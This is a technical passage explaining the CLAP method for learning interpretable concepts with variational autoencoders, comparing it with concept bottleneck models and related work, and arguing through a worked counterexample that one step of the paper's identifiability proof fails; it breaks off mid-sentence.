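# Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions, by Taeb, Ruggeri, Schnuck and Yang

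## Why predict from unlabelled concepts, and what the paper claims

CLAP, short for Concept Learning and Prediction, is a method for training image classifiers that base each prediction on a few visual features, which a person can inspect and name. Armeen Taeb, Nicolò Ruggeri, Carina Schnuck and Fanny Yang, then mostly at ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Provable Concept Learning for Interpretable Predictions Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022). The classifier learns the features without labels for them, and the paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the learned features are the ones that generated the images.

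The motivating example is a hospital that wants a classifier for chest X-rays. For each diagnosis, the classifier should show the doctor which visible features led to it, such as the shape of the heart or lungs. Researchers call a high-level property that a person can name a *concept*. The hospital has a list of diseases for each image, but nobody has labelled the concepts. Labelling them would take radiologists a great deal of time, and for some diseases they may not know beforehand which concepts to label. An ordinary neural network can learn to predict the diseases from this data, but it gives no reasons that a doctor could check.

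### Latent features, and why images alone do not reveal them

CLAP assumes that a small set of latent features generates every image. A latent feature is a variable that nobody observes directly, such as how enlarged a patient's heart is. *Core features* are latent features whose distribution depends on the label, and they are the concepts to find. Heart size is an example, because hearts tend to be larger among patients with certain diseases. *Style features*, such as the exposure of the film, also affect the image but carry no information about the disease.

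The usual tool for estimating latent features is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution over latent features $z$, and the decoder maps latent features back to an image. Ideally, training would maximise the likelihood of the images, $p(x)$, but computing it means integrating over every possible setting of the latent features. Training therefore maximises a lower bound:

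$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x\mid z)$ is the decoder's, and $p(z)$ is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution in which the features are independent. The first term grows when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior.

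After training, one can vary a single latent feature while holding the others fixed, and decode the results. The resulting row of images, called a *latent traversal*, shows what the feature controls. A traversal is only helpful if the feature controls one thing. A representation is *disentangled* when each learned feature responds to a single underlying factor of the data. *Identifiability* is stricter, and requires that the data distribution and the assumptions together allow only one set of latent features, apart from harmless changes such as a different order or scale.

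In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model. A small case gives the idea. Suppose that heart size $z_1$ and lung density $z_2$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two mixed features:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

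These are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from $u$, with the same frequencies, as the original decoder does from $z$. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well, however many X-rays we collect. But a doctor looking at a traversal of $u_1$ would see the heart grow and the lungs become denser at the same time, and could not name the feature.

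Solving this problem requires more information, which labels can provide. If a disease makes heart size vary more between patients but doesn't affect lung density, then $u_1$ and $u_2$ become correlated among patients with that disease, so assuming that features are independent within each disease group would rule out the mixed version. Labels on the concepts themselves address the problem more directly, and the main methods differ in which kind of label they require.

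### What the available methods need

Many explanation methods leave the classifier as it is and fit an explanation after training. Pixel attribution scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. Their method finds a direction in the trained network's internal space that corresponds to a concept, and measures how sensitive the predictions are to it. Such tools are appealing because a hospital, for example, could apply them to a classifier it already owns.

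The CLAP paper argues against explanations fitted after training because they may not reflect the model's reasoning. Such an explanation is a separate approximation, so a doctor may find it convincing while the network relies on something else. The paper cites Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2018 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong about the model somewhere. Pixel scores have the further weakness that a bright patch over the heart shows the doctor where to look but not whether size, shape or density mattered.

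In all the concept-based classifiers below, we can inspect only the step from concepts to label. A deep network still computes the concepts from the pixels, and that step is opaque. If the concepts do not mean what the doctor thinks they mean, the explanation fails, just as a bad explanation fitted afterwards would.

The best-known design of this type is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It first predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In their tests, it was about as accurate as standard networks at grading osteoarthritis in X-rays and identifying bird species. A user can also correct a wrong concept at test time to get a new prediction, and such corrections improved accuracy substantially. But training requires concept labels. The hospital faces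 both problems that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues describe in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models: labelling concepts takes extensive expert effort, and a complete list of concepts may not even be known in advance.

Pretrained models can now partly replace the experts. A language model generates a list of concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which links images with text, scores how well each image matches each concept. As Knab and colleagues observe, this may only swap one limiting assumption for another, since the pretrained model's scores have to reflect the intended meaning of each concept. That assumption is often reasonable for everyday photographs, but someone would still have to check it for a subtle sign in an X-ray.

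Self-explaining neural networks (SENN), from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola in 2018, need no concept labels. They learn their own concepts with an autoencoder, under a sparsity penalty that encourages different concepts to activate on different images. SENN has the same data requirement as CLAP, so it is one of CLAP's closest competitors. But it provides no reason to expect that the learned concepts are the right ones. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) point out in *GlanceNets* that sparsity alone cannot exclude features that mean nothing to a person, and they regard the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement as a core limitation of the approach.

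Marconato and colleagues' own method, GlanceNets, is a VAE that uses concept labels, which may cover only a small share of the images or come from a separate dataset. It divides the latent features into concepts, which feed the classifier, and opaque factors, which are used only to reconstruct the image. They also give a definition of interpretability that is useful beyond their model. A learned feature is *aligned* with a true factor if it depends only on that factor and the relation is monotonic, so that the feature always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

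Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, doubt that human concepts and generative factors match one to one. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, "black hair" combines a colour with everything that makes up hair, and "attractiveness" depends on many factors at once. CoLiDR therefore learns the factors with a VAE and then combines them into concepts, for which it needs human annotations. The criticism also applies to some extent to CLAP, which treats the core factors themselves as the concepts. Sinha and colleagues also object that CLAP's features are unidentifiable because it uses no concept labels.

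| Method | Needed besides images and task labels | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fitted after training | A trained classifier; for concept activation vectors, also a way to specify each concept | An account of an existing model, which may not match its reasoning |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels, or a pretrained model to supply them | Predictions from named concepts that a user can correct |
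| SENN | Nothing | Learned concepts, with no guarantee about their meaning |
| GlanceNets | Concept labels for at least some images | Named concepts aligned with true factors, under assumptions |
| CoLiDR | Concept labels | Named concepts built out of smaller factors |
| CLAP | Nothing, but the task labels must be informative enough | The true core features, under assumptions, for an expert to name |

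Most current work is in the rows with named concepts. The number of publications that Knab and colleagues surveyed rises from 2 in 2020 to 50 in 2025, and the work increasingly uses language and vision-language models. The survey distinguishes top-down methods, which fix the concepts first and then learn to detect them, from bottom-up methods, which find patterns in the data and attach meanings later. CLAP works bottom-up, although it is not among the models the survey classifies. Only two of those models use disentanglement to find the features and people to name them, as CLAP does. Bottom-up methods often produce hundreds or thousands of features, too many to inspect comfortably, so a method that returns only the few features that matter would still be useful in 2026.

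### Leakage

Research on *leakage* suggests that a hospital can still have problems even if it can afford concept labels. Leakage is information in a learned concept score beyond the concept the score is named after.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate leakage with an animal classifier that uses the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts cannot separate them. But the classifier usually works with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. During training, the concept predictor can learn to give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The label predictor can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities. Training favours this because the small distortion reduces concept accuracy only slightly and improves label accuracy a lot.

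The explanation shown to the user is then "fur and tail, therefore cat", which is not how the classifier reached its answer. A user who corrects "fur" by setting it to exactly 1 also removes the hidden signal and may make the prediction worse.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed the extent of the effect in an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe. They trained a model on handwritten digits with just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then used the two concept scores to sort images of all the other digits into odd and even. The sorting was significantly more accurate than chance, though none of these images contained a 4 or a 5. More concept labels do not help here, because the more closely the scores match the two known digits, the more information they can carry about digits that resemble them.

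Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It requires each score $z_j$ to predict its concept $c_j$, and nothing in it requires $z_j$ to contain only that. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The remedy they propose is to minimise the information that the score carries about the image $X$ once the concept is known:

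$$\min\; I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

In practice they add a penalty that pulls the score towards a fixed value for each state of the concept, +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. All furry animals then get nearly the same "fur" score, so the score can carry little extra information about whether an animal is a cat. The diagnosis seems convincing, but the penalty needs the true value of $c_j$ for the training images, so a hospital without concept labels can't use it.

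Another option is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor, which blocks the hidden signal. The price is accuracy whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the available information about the label $y$ that the concepts $c$ capture:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

A value of 1 means that the image $x$ adds nothing once the concepts are known. For lower values, they let the model discover extra concepts from the data, which they concede may be impossible to interpret. Even with labels, then, a user can end up with features that the model discovered and somebody has to interpret. According to Knab and colleagues, there is also no standard protocol for measuring leakage.

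### What the paper claims for CLAP

CLAP trains two VAEs that share a decoder, and makes predictions using only the one that needs no labels as input. The formal claims are about what this training produces with unlimited data.

The central claim is that CLAP finds the true core features without concept labels. In the theorem, the learned core features $\hat{Z}_c$ equal the true ones $Z_c$ up to scaling and permutation. Each learned feature is a rescaled copy of exactly one true feature, which excludes mixtures like the heart-and-lung example above and would also exclude leakage from one true feature into another. The theorem cannot exclude mistakes in naming. If a radiologist labels a feature "heart shape" after looking at a few traversals, but the feature tracks something broader, the name will mislead later users.

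The paper also claims optimal accuracy. The label has the same distribution given the learned core features as it has given the whole image:

$$Y \mid \hat{Z}_c \;\overset{dist}{=}\; Y \mid X$$

No classifier with access to every pixel could do better on average than one that uses only the concepts. In the terms of Havasi and colleagues, the completeness score would be 1. An expert who lists concepts by hand has no guarantee that the list will be complete in this sense.

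These predictions come from a simple classifier on top of the features. In the paper's experiments it is linear, so the evidence for a disease is a weighted sum, and a doctor can see how much each feature contributed. But the theorem's guarantee of optimal accuracy assumes that the best possible predictor of the label from the true core features belongs to the chosen class of simple classifiers. If a disease shows only in a particular combination of heart shape and lung shape, a weighted sum may miss it, and the guarantee would not cover that model.

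Finally, the user does not need to know how many concepts there are. They only need to provide at least as many latent features as the data has, counting both core and style features, and a penalty during training switches off the surplus. According to the theorem, the number of features left with predictive power equals the number of true concepts.

All of this depends on the true features being ones that an expert can interpret. The workshop abstract of *Provable Concept Learning for Interpretable Predictions Using Variational Autoencoders* states this as an assumption that the data-generating mechanism "involves interpretable concepts". The theorem shows that the learned features match the true ones, but not that a radiologist has a word for them. If a disease appears as a texture that nobody recognises, CLAP should return that texture.

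### History and place in the group's work

The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in April 2022 and revised it that July. They also presented it at the AI4Science workshop at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their poster, *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions*, describes one goal of machine learning for science as building a model whose predictions are interpretable and whose learned concepts are close to the "true" mechanism. The full paper's abstract reports "promising results" on chest X-rays, while the workshop abstract is slightly more confident, stating that CLAP effectively discovers interpretable factors for classifying diseases.

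Yang leads the statistical machine learning (SML) group at ETH Zurich, which works on trustworthy machine learning. In *Postdoctoral Researcher in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a job advertisement published in November 2025 under the name of the Immigration Policy Lab, the group lists interpretability among the field's mathematical foundations, along with robustness, privacy, memorization and unlearning. It also lists interpretability among the challenges of real-world applications. Judging by publications, interpretability is a small part of Yang's work. Of the 44 entries up to 2026 in ML Anthology's bibliography *Yang, Fanny*, only this paper has a title on interpretable prediction. Most of the others concern robustness, privacy, generalization and causal questions. Yang was also second advisor to Marcinkevics, whose ETH thesis is on interpretable and explainable machine learning.

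In EPFL's notice for a 2023 talk, *Surprising failures of standard practices in ML*, Yang describes these interests as distribution shift, hidden confounding and the generalization of very large models. The talk covered two standard techniques that can backfire when data is scarce. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed examples, can make a classifier less robust, and active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples to label, can do worse than choosing them at random. CLAP's guarantee, by contrast, assumes unlimited data, and the paper leaves the small datasets common in science to future research.

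## Building and training the classifier

*Provable Concept Learning for Interpretable Predictions Using Variational Autoencoders* derives CLAP's two VAEs from an assumption about how labels, features and images are related. A hospital that wants to use the classifier should first consider whether its own data could have arisen in the way the paper assumes.

### The assumed data process

In the model, the patient's diseases come first. They influence the core features, such as the shape of the heart. Style features, such as the patient's build or the type of scanner, arise independently of the diseases. Core and style features together then produce the image. Let $Y$ be the label vector, which holds all the labels of one image, for example a yes or no for each of 14 diseases. Let $Z$ contain the core features $Z_c$ followed by the style features $Z_s$. Then

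$$Z \mid Y=y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu_y\\ \mu\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}D_y & 0\\ 0 & G\end{pmatrix}\right), \qquad X = f(Z)+\varepsilon$$

The means $\mu_y$ and variances $D_y$ of the core features can differ between label vectors. $D_y$ is diagonal, so core features are independent among patients with the same diseases. Style features may depend on each other, but their mean $\mu$ and covariance $G$ are the same for every patient. The function $f$ is continuous and never maps two different sets of features to the same image, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

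Core features can still be correlated across the whole hospital, because one disease may change several of them. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, give the example of wings and feathers, which are related among animals but independent among birds. Their model also separates features that depend on the class from those that do not, but it does not assume normal distributions.

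The arrow from disease to visible feature makes sense for an X-ray, since a disease changes the body and the body determines the image. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest testing the direction by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing an image of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so there the disease causes the image. But if a doctor looks at the image and records "benign" or "suspicious", an edit could change the label, so the arrow runs from image to label.

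Labels from radiology reports are harder to categorize because, as Castro and colleagues point out, a radiologist may rely on blood tests and other results as well as the image. The chest X-rays in CLAP's experiments have labels of this kind. Both the images and the labels come from the dataset introduced in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), which used language-processing software to find disease names in radiologists' reports.

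If the label follows from the image, core features may not be independent among images with the same label. Suppose a radiologist writes "infiltration" whenever the lungs look hazy or the border of the heart looks blurred. Among patients with that label, anyone without hazy lungs must have a blurred heart border, so the two features are correlated and a diagonal $D_y$ is wrong.

The paper's synthetic tests also depart from the model. For MPI3D, a dataset of images of simple objects, the authors computed four yes-or-no labels from each object's colour, shape and size. Under their rules, a cube with four "no" labels must be red or blue if it is small, and white, brown or olive if it is large. Size and colour are therefore dependent given the labels. CLAP still separated them, so it seems to tolerate some violations of the model.

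Style features may also depend on the label. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites earlier work in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip fracture labels. Experiments in *Mask of Truth* showed that classifiers can rely on irrelevant parts of medical images, with strong evidence in chest X-rays. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine, traces of that machine in the image count as a core feature under CLAP's definition, and CLAP might present them as a concept. That could help a doctor who recognises the machine in the traversal, but the core features would then include more than signs of disease. On their workshop poster, Taeb and colleagues list dependence between style features and the label as work in progress.

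### Concepts that change with the task

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, object to the arrow from label to features altogether. They argue that the factors that generate a dataset stay fixed, while the useful concepts vary with the task. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether an image shows a heart on the left, so the relevant concept combines shape with horizontal position. If the task changes to finding a heart in the top half of the same images, the concept combines shape with vertical position. They call CLAP perhaps the closest approach to theirs, but criticise it for making the generative factors depend on the task.

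CLAP's split into core and style features partly addresses this objection. Horizontal position would be a core feature in the first task and a style feature in the second, so the set of concepts does change with the labels. But CLAP would return shape and position as separate concepts, with no layer to combine them into "heart on the left", and a weighted sum can only approximate a rule that requires both. CLAP must also be retrained for each new task, whereas Sinha and colleagues aim to learn factors that any task can use. Their method needs labels for those factors, which the hospital in our example doesn't have.

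Their criticism of the arrow from label to features is strongest for tasks that someone invents after the images exist, because asking whether a heart is on the left doesn't affect its position. For diseases, letting the features depend on the label seems right.

### The prediction VAE

The prediction VAE is the half of CLAP that classifies new images. Its encoder $q_p$ takes only the image and estimates all the features. A decoder reconstructs the image from them, and a simple classifier $p_\psi$ predicts the label vector from the core features alone. Training maximises

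$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}_{q_p(Z\mid X)}\left[\log p_f(X\mid Z)+\log p_\psi(Y\mid Z_c)\right]-D_{KL}\left(q_p(Z\mid X)\,\|\,p_p(Z)\right)$$

This is a lower bound on $\log p(X,Y)$, the joint log-likelihood of the image and label. It adds a term that rewards accurate prediction to the ordinary VAE bound, and its prior $p_p(Z)$ is a mixture of normal distributions with one component per label vector.

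A model trained this way can predict very well and still mix the concepts. Suppose the score for a disease is $0.8z_1+2.0z_2$, where $z_1$ is heart size and $z_2$ is lung density. If the model instead learns $u_1$ and $u_2$, the mixed features from the earlier example, the score $1.98u_1-0.85u_2$ is the same for every patient, up to rounding, and the decoder can undo the mixing as before. Training for reconstruction and prediction therefore doesn't favor the features that a doctor could name over the mixed ones.

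The paper concludes that the learned core features could be any linear transformation of the true ones. In theory, this may be too pessimistic. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) describes how Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that a prior made of distinct normal clusters can itself rule out arbitrary rotations. The prediction VAE has a prior of this type. But its encoder must infer each patient's cluster from the images alone, and when Taeb and colleagues trained only the prediction VAE, several true factors changed together in a single traversal.

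### The concept-learning VAE

The concept-learning VAE uses the label to separate the features. It maximises a lower bound on $\log p(X\mid Y)$, the log-likelihood of the image when the label vector is already known:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cl} = \mathbb{E}_{q_{cl}(Z\mid X,Y)}\left[\log p_f(X\mid Z)\right]-D_{KL}\left(q_{cl}(Z\mid X,Y)\,\|\,p_{cl}(Z\mid Y)\right)$$

The prior $p_{cl}(Z\mid Y)$ now depends on the label. For each label vector, the core features have their own means and variances but must be independent. The style features have the same standard normal prior for every patient. As in the earlier example, the independence requirement rules out the mixed features $u_1$ and $u_2$, because the separate features fit the prior better and achieve a higher objective value. This works only if the labels change the core features' variances in sufficiently different ways.

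The encoder $q_{cl}$ needs the label as input because it estimates the features given both the image and the diagnosis. In a blurred X-ray, for example, a diagnosis of heart disease makes a large heart more likely, so the best estimate should take the diagnosis into account.

For the same reason, this half cannot classify new images. The hospital would have to enter the diagnosis it wants to predict to obtain the features. Training a classifier on these features wouldn't solve the problem. The encoder could pass the label through to the features, and the classifier would seem accurate only because it was recovering that label.

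### One decoder for both

CLAP trains both VAEs together with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{CLAP}=\mathcal{L}_p+\mathcal{L}_{cl}-\lambda\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a sparsity penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The important link is that both VAEs use the same decoder $f$.

The decoder determines what each feature means. If raising feature 3 makes the decoder draw a larger heart, then any encoder that works with this decoder has to store heart size in feature 3, or the reconstruction will show a heart of the wrong size. In the ideal case, without noise, only one set of features produces a given image. Both encoders must then return that set, so knowing the label doesn't change the result.

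Joint training works because the two objectives do not conflict in this ideal case. Many decoders may work equally well for the prediction VAE, including ones that mix features, but the concept-learning VAE rules out those that mix core features. A decoder with separate core features is among the best for both objectives, so it maximises their sum. The prediction encoder then estimates the separate features without receiving a label. With real images and finite training, the two encoders agree only approximately.

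The two encoders share all the weights used to estimate style features, since style should not depend on the label. Each encoder has a separate network for the core features, and the concept-learning encoder adds the label just before its final layer.

### The sparsity penalty

The hospital provides extra features to be safe, but without a penalty, redundant or style features might enter the prediction, or the model might use one feature to draw the heart and another to make the prediction. In the second case, traversing the predictive feature would show the doctor almost nothing.

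The penalty acts on two matrices. The decoder begins by multiplying the features by a matrix $B$, and the classifier begins by multiplying the core features by a matrix $C$. If column $i$ of $B$ is zero, feature $i$ has no effect on the image. If column $i$ of $C$ is zero, it has no effect on the prediction. For $k_c$ core features out of $k$ features in total, the theory uses a penalty that counts the features in use:

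$$\rho_{count}=\sum_{i=1}^{k_c}\mathbb{1}\left[\left\|(B_i,C_i)\right\|_2>0\right]+\sum_{i=k_c+1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[\left\|B_i\right\|_2>0\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A core feature adds 1 to the penalty whether the model uses it for drawing, for prediction or for both. Splitting heart size into one feature for drawing and another for prediction would add 2, so the solution with the lowest penalty uses the same feature for both.

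Gradient-based training cannot work with this count, because a small change to a nonzero column leaves it unchanged. The experiments therefore use a convex substitute:

$$\rho_{train}=\sum_{i=1}^{k_c}\left\|(B_i,C_i)\right\|_2$$

This version also favours shared features. Suppose the drawing column has length 3 and the prediction column has length 4. The penalty is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ if both columns belong to the same feature, and $3+4=7$ if they belong to different features.

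But unlike the count, the substitute does not penalise style features, and it penalises large columns more than small ones. Training can also reduce the substitute without removing a feature, by shrinking the entries of $B$ and having later decoder layers amplify the result. The theorem is about the count, so we still need to check whether the surplus features switch off in a trained model.

### Training settings

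The authors gave every model 10 core and 20 style features and used images of 64×64 pixels, which is coarse for an X-ray. They trained for 150,000 steps with batches of 132 images. The classifier was linear, with separate weights for each label. They also multiplied the prediction term $\log p_\psi(Y\mid Z_c)$ by a weight that varied by dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Prediction weight | Sparsity weight $\lambda$ |
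|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Simple objects | 50 | 0.05 |
| Shapes3D | Rendered 3D objects | 10 | 0.0001 |
| SmallNORB | Objects in black and white | 50 | 0.01 |
| PlantVillage | Tomato leaves | 200 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-ray | Chest radiographs | 200 | 0.05 |

The prediction weights are probably large because reconstruction adds up errors over at least 4,096 pixel values, while prediction involves at most 14 labels. Without extra weight, the labels would have little influence on training. In the paper's theory the weight makes no difference, because one solution maximises all the terms at once. It may matter in practice, since Sinha and colleagues found in their own model that more weight on classification raised accuracy but sharply reduced disentanglement. A hospital training CLAP on new data would have to choose both weights again, and the authors chose theirs by looking at traversals.

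### Reading a prediction

At test time the encoder of the prediction VAE gives an average estimate for each core feature, and the linear classifier multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Take an invented patient with two core features, heart shape at 1.5 and lung shape at −0.5. Let their weights for some disease be 0.8 and 2.0, and leave out any constant term. The score is

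$$0.8\times1.5+2.0\times(-0.5)=1.2-1.0=0.2$$

The logistic function turns this into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2})\approx0.55$. The doctor can see that heart shape counted in favour of the disease and lung shape counted against it by almost as much.

The weights 0.8 and 2.0 are *global* because they are the same for every patient, while the contributions 1.2 and −1.0 are *local* because they are specific to this patient. The unsupervised concept model in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also measures a concept's importance in a prediction by multiplying its weight by its value.

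Global weights are easy to misread because the scale of a learned feature is arbitrary. Suppose another training run produces the same lung feature with values ten times as large. The patient's value becomes −5, the weight falls to 0.2, and the contribution is still −1.0. The images and the probability are also unchanged. But heart shape now has the larger weight instead of lung shape, so a doctor who ranked the concepts by their raw weights would reach opposite conclusions from two equivalent models.

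To compare different concepts, the hospital should first put the features on a shared scale, for instance by dividing each one by its standard deviation across patients and multiplying its weight by the same number. If the standard deviation of lung shape was 1 before the stretch and 10 after it, the adjusted weight is 2.0 in both cases. Local contributions don't change when a feature is stretched, but they depend on where its zero lies. They are easier to interpret if the hospital subtracts each feature's average across patients and adjusts the constant term to match, because they then measure how far this patient's heart or lungs move the score from an average patient's.

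Comparing a concept's weights across diseases is safer, because rescaling a feature changes all its weights by the same factor. The paper makes such a comparison for its X-ray model, where lung shape has a higher weight for lung infiltration than for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

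## Checking whether the guarantee applies

*Provable Concept Learning for Interpretable Predictions Using Variational Autoencoders* states its guarantee in two parts, Lemma 1 for the concept-learning VAE alone and Theorem 1 for CLAP as a whole. Both hold only under certain conditions, which a hospital should check against its own data. One step in the proof is wrong, so the printed conditions are not enough, but stricter ones are.

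### The conditions

Lemma 1 shows that the learned core features equal the true ones, up to order and scale, if the model has the right number of features. Theorem 1 extends this result to models with extra features and also guarantees optimal predictions, but it requires a condition on the classifier.

| Condition | Meaning for chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| The data follow the assumed process | Core features are normal and independent among patients with the same diseases, and style does not depend on disease |
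| The true map from features to images and the learned decoder are continuous and one-to-one | No two combinations of heart, lungs and style give the same X-ray |
| Between some two label vectors, every core variance changes by its own factor, and no factor is 1 | For example, heart size varies half as much among sick patients, and lung density a third as much |
| The best predictor of the label from the true core features is in the chosen simple class (Theorem 1 only) | If the classifier is linear, no other rule could predict the diseases better |
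| Training reaches a perfect optimum on unlimited data | No real hospital meets this exactly |
| Images contain no noise | An X-ray determines its features exactly |

The one-to-one condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. A chest X-ray is a flat projection, so the image might stay almost unchanged if the heart grows only from front to back.

The variance condition concerns how much features vary, so a disease that enlarges every heart by the same amount does not meet it. In an appendix, the CLAP paper relaxes the condition so that different pairs of label vectors can separate different pairs of features, which means no single disease has to affect every feature. But the hospital cannot check either version beforehand, because nobody observes the true features.

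Another appendix extends Lemma 1 to noisy images. Noise blurs the distribution of the clean images, and a Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication by the transform of the noise distribution. If the noise has a known distribution whose transform is never zero, such as a normal distribution, dividing by that transform recovers the distribution of the clean images. Training then finds the right probability distribution over a patient's core features, given the image and the diagnosis, rather than the features' exact values.

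This extension does not cover the prediction VAE. Theorem 1 requires both encoders to return identical features. They cannot do this for a blurred X-ray, because only one of them receives the diagnosis as input.

### How the labels rule out linear mixtures

To illustrate the variance condition, suppose there are two core features, heart size $z_1$ and lung density $z_2$, both with mean zero, and one yes-or-no label. The covariance matrix is the identity $I$ among healthy patients (label 0) and $\mathrm{diag}(1/2,\,1/3)$ among sick ones (label 1). The variances change by factors of 1/2 and 1/3, as the condition requires.

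Now suppose the model learns the mixed features from the earlier example, $u_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. This is a 45° rotation combined with a reflection. Their covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u\mid 0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u\mid 1)=\begin{pmatrix}5/12&1/12\\1/12&5/12\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation doesn't change the covariance of the features among healthy patients, so their data doesn't help distinguish the mixed features from the original ones. Among sick patients, the mixed features have a covariance of 1/12, or a correlation of 0.2. CLAP's prior requires independence, so the mixed features fit it worse than the original ones.

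If both variances had halved, the covariance among sick patients would have been $\tfrac12 I$ before and after the rotation, and the mixing would have gone unnoticed, so the factors must differ from each other. They must also differ from 1, because style features keep the same variance under every label, and a core feature that did the same could mix with them.

The general argument for linear mixtures works the same way. After rescaling, any mixture that keeps the healthy patients' features independent is a rotation or reflection. The unequal variances of the sick patients' features then fix the directions, as in principal component analysis. The underlying result, stated in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022), is that uncorrelated components with unequal variances can be recovered up to order and sign if the mixing is orthogonal.

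### A nonlinear mixture that goes unnoticed

The proof still has to exclude nonlinear mixtures. Its one-line argument is that continuous one-to-one maps that preserve Gaussianity are linear. This is true for a single feature but false for two. The density of a standard normal distribution in the plane depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating each point by an angle that varies with that distance leaves the distribution unchanged, even though the map is nonlinear.

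That swirl alone does not refute the lemma, because it would distort the features of the sick patients. We need a map that preserves both groups at once. Their densities are

$$p_0(z)\propto e^{-\frac12(z_1^2+z_2^2)},\qquad p_1(z)\propto e^{-\frac12(2z_1^2+3z_2^2)}$$

The ratio $p_1/p_0$ depends only on $r=z_1^2+2z_2^2$, so it is constant along each ellipse on which $r$ is constant. This suggests moving points along the ellipses. Let every point travel for one unit of time with velocity

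$$v(z)=e^{-z_2^2/2}\,(-2z_2,\;z_1)$$

and let $\varphi$ be the map from each starting point to its end point. A flow leaves a density $p$ unchanged if $p\,v$ has zero divergence, meaning that as much probability enters every small region as leaves it. Multiplying out gives

$$p_0v\propto e^{-r/2}(-2z_2,\,z_1),\qquad p_1v\propto e^{-r}(-2z_2,\,z_1)$$

Both have the form $F(r)\,(-2z_2,\,z_1)$, and for any such field

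$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_1}\bigl[-2z_2F(r)\bigr]+\frac{\partial}{\partial z_2}\bigl[z_1F(r)\bigr]=-4z_1z_2F'(r)+4z_1z_2F'(r)=0$$

So $\varphi$ preserves the distribution of the features among healthy patients and among sick ones. It is continuous, and it is one-to-one because running the flow backwards undoes it.

The flow is not a linear map. In a numerical solution, it takes the point (1, 0) to about (0.29, 0.68). The centre stays fixed, so a linear map would take (2, 0) to twice that, about (0.58, 1.35). The flow takes it to about (1.03, 1.21) instead.

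A model can therefore store $\varphi(z)$ instead of $z$ and use a decoder that first undoes $\varphi$. This model produces the same images with the same frequencies for both groups of patients. Its features are normal and independent within each label, and their variances change by factors of 1/2 and 1/3. Every condition of Lemma 1 holds, yet each learned feature is a nonlinear mixture of heart size and lung density. A doctor looking at a traversal would see both change, by amounts that depend on the patient.

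Checking accuracy cannot reveal the problem either. The probability of disease depends only on $r$, and $\varphi$ keeps every patient on the same ellipse, so the mixed features predict exactly as well as the true ones. The sparsity penalty is also the same, because it counts two features in both cases.

The CLAP paper claims that two label values can be enough and presents this as an advantage over earlier work. The claim is false as stated, and Theorem 1 also fails because its proof uses the same assertion about linear maps. The argument still rules out all linear mixtures. Training may also happen to produce simpler decoders rather than ones that undo a swirl, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

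### The linear classifier conflicts with the model

The linear classifier in CLAP's experiments cannot meet Theorem 1's condition, because it is never optimal under the theorem's own model. In the two-feature example, with both groups equally common, the log-odds of disease are

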